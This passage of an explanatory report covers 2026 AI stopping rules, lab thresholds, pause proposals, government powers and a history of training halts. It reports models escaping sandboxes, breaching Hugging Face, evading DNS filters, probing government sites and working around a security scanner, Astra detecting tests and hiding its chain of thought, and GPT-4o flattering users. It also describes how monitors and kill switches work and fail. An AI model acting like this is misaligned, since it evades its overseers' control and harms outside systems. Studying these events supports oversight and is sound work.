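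Similar thresholds can also be reached at very different times. Anthropic's threshold for AI research is a doubling of the pace at which AI capabilities improve. OpenAI's Critical threshold is five times the 2024 pace, sustained for several months, or an AI research scientist better than any human. OpenAI's first test is a poor warning of recursive self-improvement, because the company would meet it only after months of very rapid progress.

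UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* reports a METR study from November 2026 in which AI help made Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast. That speedup is close to the threshold Anthropic defined in April and well below OpenAI's.

Meta and xAI wrote some of the plainest rules. Under Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025, the company would stop development if a model would uniquely enable a catastrophic attack and Meta could not reduce the risk. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025 required a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biological and chemical weapons, and to lie in fewer than half the cases on a test of honesty under pressure. Numerical limits are easy to check but not necessarily strict, since a model that lied 49% of the time would have passed the honesty test.

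### GPT-6 Astra: a line crossed, then a release

On 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), along with stricter security controls, and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet them. Some Astra training and testing continued under the new controls.

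Over the next few weeks, OpenAI tested Astra further. The model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that some of the material might have been in Astra's training data, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. During this test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a well-defended browser and gained full control of an operating system from an ordinary user's account.

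OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, rated the model Critical, the first time OpenAI had given any model that rating. OpenAI did so even though it could have argued that success against a browser and an operating system doesn't show success against "many" critical systems. It had begun tightening its controls more than three weeks before it was sure of the rating.

The same announcement declared Astra's safeguards sufficient, and OpenAI released the model two days later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that only a small group of testers would get its most advanced cyber features. Everyone else uses a model that OpenAI has trained to refuse requests for advanced cyber help, with classifiers and account monitoring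 to catch requests the model fails to refuse. The model still has the dangerous ability, so the case for release depends on how well these safeguards work.

In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick its models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of getting past the refusals at least once. The classifiers and account monitoring would then have to stop the attacker.

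OpenAI also gave models the hardest ExploitGym tasks in a simulation, with tempting systems nearby that they were not supposed to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to get into those systems in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. If OpenAI ran 100 such tests, Astra's true rate could still be as high as 3%, and the result would be weaker evidence if Astra recognised the simulation.

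Whether OpenAI kept to its rule depends on what "halt further development" means. OpenAI's leaders told reporters they had followed their procedure. But Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company planned to *slow* Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, and describes this as the framework's requirement. A literal halt would have stopped all work on Astra until OpenAI had set a Critical standard. OpenAI instead set new controls and let the work that met them continue. That reading is defensible, but it makes the rule much weaker than most readers would expect from the word "halt".

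The 2025 version of the framework also lacks security controls and example safeguards for Critical, where they matter most, though it describes both for High. OpenAI wrote in it that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the rewrite was under way on 18 August, after the warning about Astra. OpenAI was therefore setting the standard for Astra while preparing to release it. On 28 September, more than three weeks after Astra's release, the company was still working on a framework to codify its new training practices.

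In OpenAI's favour, crossing the threshold delayed parts of Astra's development, cost the company money and led to restrictions on the released model. OpenAI also justified the release by its safeguards and did not use the exception for competitors. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) confirms that the company later held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November.

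The threshold was a checkpoint where OpenAI had to do more before it could go on, not a line it had promised not to cross. A checkpoint is not wrong in itself. The FDA approves dangerous drugs when the benefits are large enough and doctors can manage the risks, but it does not sell the drugs it approves. OpenAI itself wrote the threshold, decided when Astra had crossed it, chose the safeguards and judged them good enough.

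### Conditions triggered by behaviour

Capability thresholds are based on what a model can do, which doesn't determine whether it stays within its permissions. The attack on Hugging Face was a problem of how models behaved. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, at High, a level where the company's framework calls for safeguards but not a halt.

Rules based on ability also fail when the developer underestimates a model. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

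In August, OpenAI added a stopping condition based on behaviour. When its monitors find a likely breach of an important security boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams. If the teams cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. If this rule had been in force in June and the monitors had raised such an alert, the on-call staff should have paused the ExploitGym test instead of advising that it could continue, because the breach was real. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

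A decision to pause also has to take effect quickly. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes OpenAI's Control Room, introduced in November, which gives each research job an identification number. Each time a job requests output from a model, the system running the model checks that the job still has permission. After a person or a monitoring system cancels a job, it stops receiving output within 35 seconds. If Control Room breaks down, every job is refused.

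CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the 35 seconds start only once a person or program has decided to intervene. It also notes that OpenAI hasn't published independent test results, how often it has used the system, or how often the alarm was false. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. The teams then have 30 minutes to investigate, so a run could continue for about an hour.

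Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI replayed the July records through its new monitors. They raised the alarm about 30 minutes after the agents had left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before the break-in at Hugging Face, so a response within an hour would have been fast enough. In a real incident in September, when a model in training reached the internet, the monitors flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

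An hour would be too slow in other cases, such as when Mythos 5 published a malicious package that reached 15 real systems in about that time. A behavioural condition can only limit the damage from something that has already started, so developers still need thresholds to decide, before a test begins, how secure it should be.

Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic has added a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained model to research future ones. The wait applies regardless of the model's ability or behaviour, so nobody has to decide whether the model has crossed a threshold, and an outsider with access to the company's records could easily check the dates. UNN notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, recommends 60 to 90 days, and attributes the shorter wait to competitive pressure.

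### Making researchers argue for continuing

Under most of these rules, work continues until someone finds a reason to stop. A safety case reverses this. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes it as an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a particular use of a system is safe enough to go ahead. Other industries where accidents can be disastrous, such as nuclear power, already use safety cases. If a developer applies the idea to training, its researchers have to explain why the next run is safe enough before they start it.

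OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier RL run continues. It describes full safety cases as an aspiration, because AI models are harder to analyse than aircraft or power stations and each increase in ability brings new complications. Six weeks later, according to Raj, OpenAI was requiring an approved safety case for every research job that uses a model as an agent. It seems more likely that some of these documents fall short of what the company called a safety case in September than that its methods improved so quickly.

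OpenAI also requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. It says the Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions and the board's committee may oversee them, which leaves open who must approve a run and who could refuse it.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) argues that developers should learn from the methods of older safety-critical industries and finds limitations in the safety cases that AI researchers have sketched so far. Its worked example is deceptive alignment, in which a model hides its real aims. A safety case for this is especially hard to make because much of the evidence comes from tests, and a deceptive model could deliberately behave well in them.

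Outsiders also need to know whether the argument is sound. Commenters on OpenAI's August slowdown asked what public evidence there was that the company had strengthened its systems. Some suspected that other labs would cite safety to explain training runs that had simply gone badly.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, gives the terms for Apollo, which will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months. They will check, among other things, whether training rewarded models for undermining their developers and whether any model tried to do so during internal use. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it cannot ask for a finding to be removed merely because it is unfavourable.

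thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September, which was to give evaluators the same access as employees. With enough access, the assessors could find the flaws in a safety case before a run continues. But their job is to report what they find, and OpenAI would still decide whether to stop.

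## Proposed limits for all developers, and governments' power to order a stop

OpenAI's decisions after reading its assessors' reports do not bind its rivals, so people inside and outside the industry have proposed limits for every frontier developer. The proposals differ in what they would measure and who would enforce them, and several specify only one of the two.

### From a six-month pause to "pacing"

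In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter called *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* called on all laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people signed, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, who announced his own AI company, xAI, that July. No major developer paused in response, and no government imposed a moratorium.

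The letter did not explain how to tell whether one model is more powerful than another. It may also have come too early. La Tercera's *Dario Amodei pide bajar la velocidad de la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive saw little point in slowing down in 2023, because models were still too weak for anyone to study deception, autonomous cyberattacks or loss of control seriously. If he was right, researchers would have learned little from a six-month pause.

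Two calls in 2025 went further. In September, more than 200 prominent people backed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do or be used for. In October, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a ban on developing AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental work. The ban would last until there was strong public support for the work and broad scientific consensus that it was safe. Neither document contains a test that a regulator could apply to a particular model.

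By 2026, some people who build AI models were also asking for limits. In July, 1,134 staff at companies including OpenAI and Anthropic signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) lists the letter among the calls that preceded OpenAI's own proposal. Anthropic had suggested "a global coordination mechanism" that could slow or even pause development. It pointed to nuclear arms control as a loose model and wanted a credible way to check that each laboratory had slowed. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he did not think this was a genuine call to slow down.

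### Amodei's five principles

In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his view that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. He wanted companies to let outside evaluators in and agree on common limits, and governments to seek an understanding with authoritarian states. Competitors that agree to slow down together may be breaking antitrust law, so the common limits need a waiver from the US government, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026).

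On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a federal law based on five principles. According to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), the law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. The first principle would require a company to assess a model's risks whenever it starts training the model or using it internally, and to disclose serious incidents.

The second principle is mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) lists the main concerns as biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Parekh's summary includes a power to block internal training as well as releases. Under the third, outside evaluators would work inside each company with access similar to an employee's, much as a regulator's staff work inside a bank.

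The fourth principle is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. After training a significantly more capable frontier model, a company would have to wait before using it to make future models more capable, with narrow exceptions for safety work. Amodei suggests a wait of 60 to 90 days at first, which an agency could extend substantially. Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumes that Anthropic will lose the ability to stop its models after six more generations, so six of the shorter 14-day waits would delay that loss by 84 days. Waits of 60 to 90 days would delay it by 12 to 18 months, roughly the extra time Amodei hoped for in September. The actual delay would probably be shorter, because the previous model can keep helping with research during each wait. A company might also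 improve its models in steps too small to count as significant.

The fifth principle is to tie the pace of development to progress on safety. UA.News reports that Amodei considers two ways to do this. A law could cap the computing power companies use to make models more capable, or it could block the training or deployment of models that pass certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety. He prefers the second and would let an agency set the thresholds. A cap on computing power would be easier to check but would not account for gains from better algorithms.

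A draft bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress, which leaked in October, is much more cautious. According to The News' *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, the government could block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington for the order, and no other department or official could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use. None of the July 2026 break-ins came close to the bill's threshold for harm.

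### OpenAI's common ceiling

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had made a different proposal on 22 November in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Developers would agree on a common ceiling, based on a score called perplexity and other measurements, and stay below it until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a person or program reads the reasoning a model writes as it works and looks for signs of misbehaviour.

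That method is becoming less reliable. Rodriguez (2026) reports in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that safety testers found Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested. When they told it that someone was reading its chain of thought, it wrote down much less.

Pachocki thinks the matter is urgent because AI could start producing a rapid series of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. He expects AI to help with safety research too, but not fast enough to keep up.

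A few hours after Amodei's November essay, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, set out a broader version in a statement for the company. They propose limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve, but developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. They want the criteria for the first threshold to focus on whether people can monitor the model. They argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond their understanding.

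Constantin points out that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that developers complied or what would happen to those that didn't. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites Reuters' observation that Pachocki's essay does not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it.

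### What perplexity measures

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Perplexity measures how well it predicts the tokens that actually come next. If a text has N tokens and the model gave the correct ones probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, then:

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

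Suppose a text has four tokens, and a model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1. The log-perplexity is 1.15 and the perplexity is about 3.2, so the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 3.2 equally likely tokens. A second model gives the same probabilities, except 0.4 for the last token. Its log-perplexity is 0.80 and its perplexity is 2.2. Lower scores are better, and a single bad guess can raise a score a lot.

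OpenAI reports log-perplexities of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A later model, at about 0.76, began producing what Pachocki calls groundbreaking results in mathematics. Assuming the usual natural logarithms, these scores mean that the models typically gave the correct token a probability of 37%, 40% and 47%. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, or a probability of about 50%, though he does not know what they will be. Exame notes that this range is an extrapolation, not the ceiling Pachocki wants developers to adopt.

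Perplexity is attractive mainly because a regulator could track it without first guessing which abilities will become dangerous. thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* quotes a METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, who thinks it is a much better basis for limits than computing power alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently. But nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which score, so regulators have no obvious place to set the limit.

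### Why laboratories' scores are hard to compare

Two models can predict a text equally well and still get different scores, because developers split text into tokens differently. Suppose one laboratory's software divides a passage into 100 tokens and another's into 125, and both models give the whole passage a log-probability of −80. The first model scores 0.80 and the second 0.64. The second would appear to be past the range that worries Pachocki, though it is no better than the first. thezvi reports a concern that OpenAI's graph may not correct for a change of this kind between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

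One solution is to divide by the text's length in bytes, the units in which computers store it, because that length does not depend on how a developer splits the text. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of AI at Microsoft, suggests that laboratories may need to report bits per byte for this reason. If the passage in the example were 400 bytes long, both models would score 0.29 bits per byte.

The laboratories would also need to test on the same text. OpenAI's scores come from its private code, which is a different test from ordinary prose. With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft tested its MAI-2 Base model on the same data and got 0.819, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. The two companies' models also split text in the same way, so the scores are directly comparable, but Suleyman calls this a special case. A shared test would have to stay secret, because models that had trained on it would score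 too well, but secrecy would make it harder for outsiders to check the results.

Improvements made after pretraining are a bigger problem, because perplexity mostly doesn't reflect them. Pachocki acknowledges that letting a model reason step by step makes it far more capable without lowering its perplexity. thezvi notes that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Most of the progress between them came from post-training and reasoning. A limit set in 2023 just beyond GPT-4's score would therefore have done little to slow OpenAI until pretraining began to improve quickly again.

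The exact level of a ceiling also matters more as scores fall. No text is fully predictable, so perplexity has a minimum, but nobody knows what it is. Pachocki expects smaller improvements in the score to bring larger jumps in intelligence as models approach that minimum.

Anthropic has not published comparable scores, and thezvi suggests that stock-market rules may make it hard for the company to publish them before 14 December. Based on a model by Armstrong and colleagues, publishing them without an agreement to slow down could also intensify the race.

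The table summarises the proposals for common limits.

| Proposal | What it would measure | What it would stop | Who would enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, 2023 | Whether a model is "more powerful than GPT-4", with no test given | Training, for at least six months | Developers, or governments if they refused |
| *Statement on Superintelligence*, 2025 | Scientific consensus and public support | Development of superintelligence | Not stated |
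| Amodei's waiting period | Days since a new model finished training | Using it to improve future models' capabilities | A federal agency |
| Amodei's capability thresholds | Capabilities, compared with progress on safety | Training or deployment | A federal agency |
| Pachocki's ceiling | Perplexity and other measurements | Development beyond the ceiling | Not stated |
| Altman and Brockman's evolving limits | Perplexity, other tests and the quality of safeguards | Progress past each threshold | Not stated |

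### Rivals at home and abroad

President Trump has argued for lighter rules, saying China might catch up, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). To address this, Amodei wants the United States to hold China back as well by blocking exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, cutting off its remote access to data centres and taking stronger measures against copying American models.

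His own figures show how much depends on those controls. WPXI reports his estimate that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If the waiting periods delayed American companies by 12 to 18 months in total and Chinese developers kept up their pace, the lead would disappear. But Chinese developers who learn from American models would also slow down somewhat, since they would have less to copy. thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* argues that the American lead is larger than Amodei thinks.

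China is unlikely to join a slowdown on these terms. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Xi Jinping described Amodei's September proposal as a "Cold War playbook". China's *Global Times* called it an attempt to preserve American dominance. Amodei wants China to cooperate on safety but also wants to deny it the chips it needs to compete, which makes cooperation harder to achieve.

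American companies have not all slowed down either. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a collection of mostly hostile reactions to Amodei's November essay, points out that Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had supported Amodei's call in September. Google's releases are a good reason to doubt voluntary restraint, but they support Amodei's case for a law, which would bind Google too.

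### Who would write the rules

Critics accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture, in which a leading company shapes the rules to keep out competitors. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, made this charge in 2025. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, argues that rules only companies with many lawyers can afford to follow would let incumbents shut out new competitors. Limiting the rules to frontier companies would exempt most start-ups, but a start-up that reached the frontier would have to comply.

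The leaked bill gave critics more grounds for objection, because a company that the law would regulate had proposed a very high threshold for intervention, and the bill would have overridden some state laws. Anthropic later promised to revise the provision on state laws, and Amodei now argues that federal law should set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. The economist Alex Tabarrok, cited by UA.News, replies that real regulatory capture happens slowly and mostly in private, whereas the argument over AI is public.

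Le Pogam also objects that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but ignores the officials who would control the off switch. An agency that can block a training run could use that power to punish a company for political reasons. Requiring a judge's approval, as the draft bill does, offers some protection, but a hearing takes time and the developer would know far more about the model than the judge.

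thezvi has nearly the opposite worry, that regulators would be too weak. He supports mandatory risk reports but thinks a company that wanted to game them could do so easily. He makes a similar point about tests. The major developers already test their models, so a legal duty to test changes little unless a bad result has consequences.

The more immediate obstacle is the president. Alberto reports that Trump rejected the September proposal, saying "whoever wins AI wins". Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, expects the balance of power in Washington to shift soon, and Democrats will take control of Congress in January 2027. Trump could still veto a bill, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in both houses.

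### The case for a full stop

Some critics think slowing down is not enough. Häggström compares AI development to driving near the edge of the Grand Canyon in thick fog, where the driver needs to stop the car. He argues that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that outcome, whatever its competitors do. This position is called "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness" (SURA). Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently.

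Amodei considers a pause infeasible because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He also considers it undesirable, because AI has great benefits and he believes developers can build it safely. thezvi wants him to separate these reasons by saying whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. If he would, his disagreement with the critics is mainly about enforcement; otherwise, it is about how dangerous AI is and how much people would lose from a delay.

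Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe building AI safely was impossible. He does not say what evidence would change his mind, so this is not a stopping condition. thezvi doubts that Anthropic would recognise such evidence and act on it.

### What governments can order today

No authority in the European Union or the United States has clear legal power to order a developer to stop a training run because the model might be dangerous. Governments have more power over models already on the market, and some can demand information about what happens before release.

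The EU's AI Act grants the strongest powers over released models. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Under Article 93, the European Commission can ask a developer to reduce a serious risk, restrict a model's availability, or withdraw or recall it. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers that refuse, by up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

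Those powers mostly do not cover training inside a laboratory. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service. Internal use is less clear, because it can count as putting a system into service. Developers of models with systemic risk must also reduce risks that arise from development. The Commission could therefore argue that it may demand changes to further training of a model it already regulates, though a developer would probably contest that in court.

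California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it creates an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law does not require an outside audit. It lets the state seek fines of up to $1 million per violation, but not halt a model. In 2024 the governor vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely.

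SB 53 also defines incidents narrowly. Losing control of a model counts only if somebody dies or is injured. A model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls counts only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A developer could plausibly argue that an incident like the Hugging Face break-in meets neither condition.

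New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident and creates a state office to oversee them. The legislature first passed a version that would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law dropped that ban.

The federal government has already stopped the release of a model without a law written for that purpose. Anthropic halted access to two of its models on 12 June 2026 because of export-control restrictions. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and access resumed the next day. Mandiner's *Kikapcsolási jogot adnának az amerikai kormánynak a mesterséges intelligencia fölött* (2026) reports that Representative Ted Lieu called it awkward for the Commerce Department to use an export law to hold back Anthropic's models. Export law controls what foreigners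 can obtain, so it would be an even more awkward way to stop an American company from training a model at home. A president could try to use emergency powers instead, and the courts would have to decide whether those powers applied.

Courts can also order companies to stop an activity. The Bulgarian news site Actualno mentions a lawsuit that seeks to make Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX stop developing AI. A judge would need a legal basis for such an order, and none of the laws above clearly provides one.

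Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary, has no legal force and adds no power to order a halt. Amodei welcomed it, but warned that one company breaking its voluntary commitments would be enough to put the public at risk.

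After Trump and Xi met in September, the United States and China announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a continuing dialogue on AI. The channel could help one government warn the other about an escaped AI agent, but it does not limit what developers in either country can train. China's rules for generative AI mainly cover services offered to the public, but its government has enough influence over Chinese companies that it could probably stop a training run without a specific law.

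Several proposals in Congress would strengthen the US government's oversight of AI developers. Lieu's bill would require developers to report incidents to the government and plan responses ranging from an initial slowdown to a complete shutdown. The House FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models, but developers could still train them.

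## When AI companies have halted training, testing or release

Governments have little power to stop a training run, so AI companies have ordered almost every halt themselves. One exception came in June 2026, when an export restriction led Anthropic to cut off access to two models. Before 2026, companies mostly withdrew products that the public had already complained about. In 2026 they also began to suspend training and testing, usually because a model had reached the internet without permission.

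### Early withdrawals, 2016 to 2025

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations, on Twitter in March 2016. Users got it to post racist abuse, and Microsoft took it down after about 16 hours. The company said it would bring Tay back only when it could better anticipate malicious users. A week later, Microsoft accidentally switched Tay back on during testing and took it down again.

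Facebook researchers said they had trained two bots to bargain with each other over books, hats and balls, and had rewarded them for good deals but not for readable English, so the bots drifted into repetitive shorthand. The researchers said they changed the set-up because they wanted bots that could bargain with people. In 2017, many news outlets reported that Facebook had shut the bots down in alarm because they had invented their own language. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, objected that changing an experiment's settings is not "shutting down" an AI, or researchers would be shutting one down every time they stopped a job on a computer.

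In November 2022, Meta withdrew the public demo of Galactica, a model for writing about science, about three days after launching it, because users had shown that it wrote convincing nonsense. Researchers could still get the weights and run the model themselves.

In April 2025, OpenAI began rolling back an update that had made GPT-4o flatter its users, about three days after the update had reached everyone. Some testers had said before the launch that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had relied on good test scores and the reactions of trial users. It then promised that such concerns could block future launches, which is a rudimentary stopping condition.

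### OpenAI's pause after the Hugging Face attack

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI stopped its research models from running code, but soon allowed it again with restrictions. It also paused RL training for two weeks, which gave staff time to harden the training systems and extend the monitoring. The largest planned RL run stayed on hold until 28 August, when, according to OpenAI, new safety and security requirements were in place. OpenAI stressed in *Pacing our model development* that this was "not a pause on all research, training, or customer-facing products".

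Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the pause as the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety, and says the company's framework had committed it to a pause once a model reached the Critical threshold. Managers seem to have stopped RL training on their own judgement, although the article implies that the framework required it. In a post on 18 August, OpenAI described the two-week pause as already over, so it must have begun by about 4 August. The same post dates the company's finding that Astra might be Critical to 7 August, so the threshold explains only the later restrictions on Astra.

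OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Two weeks later, it wrote that it had paused the training after the attack to harden its systems. The statements are compatible because the first concerns only the safeguards, not the pause, but the attack is the most likely reason for the timing.

The restrictions on Astra did follow a written threshold, and some lasted longer. On 18 August, many Astra and cyber-related workloads had not yet moved to more secure environments. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the government that Astra's release would be delayed.

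### The halt of September 2026

On 20 September, 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest run, an internal research model in training bypassed the block on internet access. It found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that turns web names into network addresses, and used it to ask an outside chatbot a research question. The monitors raised an alert promptly, but according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the automatic shutdown failed and the run continued for another two and a half hours, until someone stopped it by hand.

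The escape met the stopping condition that OpenAI had added in August, under which staff had 30 minutes to dismiss such an alert or pause the run. OpenAI missed that deadline by about two hours. Its later Control Room addresses this failure.

The August rule covered only the run that had escaped, but OpenAI's managers suspended training, testing and tool use for all the company's most capable models.

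News reports disagree about what caused the wider halt and when the escape happened. TechSpot, citing OpenAI's incident report, links the halt to the escape, which it dates to 20 September. *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, an Associated Press story published by KQED, says the decision came hours after OpenAI disclosed on Friday 25 September that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites over the summer. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, a Reuters report by Singh, dates the escape to 2 September.

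The Reuters date is probably a typing error for the 20th. OpenAI resumed RL training on 1 October and says the halt lasted 11 days, which fits a start on 20 September. The other two versions can both be right if the escape caused the halt and the disclosures affected when OpenAI announced it. Alternatively, OpenAI may have stopped one run on the 20th and the rest only on the 25th, in which case most of the work stopped for about six days.

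OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" in place. Before resuming, it had to check that its fixes worked and carry out more simulated attacks. It also abandoned the run that had escaped and planned to train a new model from scratch, with changes to improve its alignment.

OpenAI resumed frontier training without live internet access. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company used its strongest models to attack the new defences. The models found ways out of hardened virtual machines (simulated computers that isolate a program from the real machine), new routes to the internet and ways to communicate between tasks that were supposed to be separate. On 22 October, three weeks after the restart, METR and Redwood Research reported several more weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems.

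Kahn (2026) points out in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the security upgrades after July had also proved insufficient. Both times OpenAI decided for itself that the repairs were good enough. It would be better to require outside testers to attack the repaired system before training resumes.

OpenAI matched its fixes to the failures in an earlier case, when it temporarily withdrew staff access to a model meant for very long tasks. The model had openly written to its user that it was working around a security scanner. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI then added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it, along with new tests based on what had gone wrong. OpenAI also changed the training, because the model had been retaining instructions less reliably during long sessions.

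### Models held back from release

On 28 September, while OpenAI's training was still suspended, news broke that the company was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, OpenAI's researchers had raised safety concerns, and the company needed to weigh the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI's written thresholds measure only capability, so this decision also seems to have been a judgement call.

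OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after the news. GPT-6.1 had been due in October, so customers waited about two and a half to seven weeks longer than planned for a new version.

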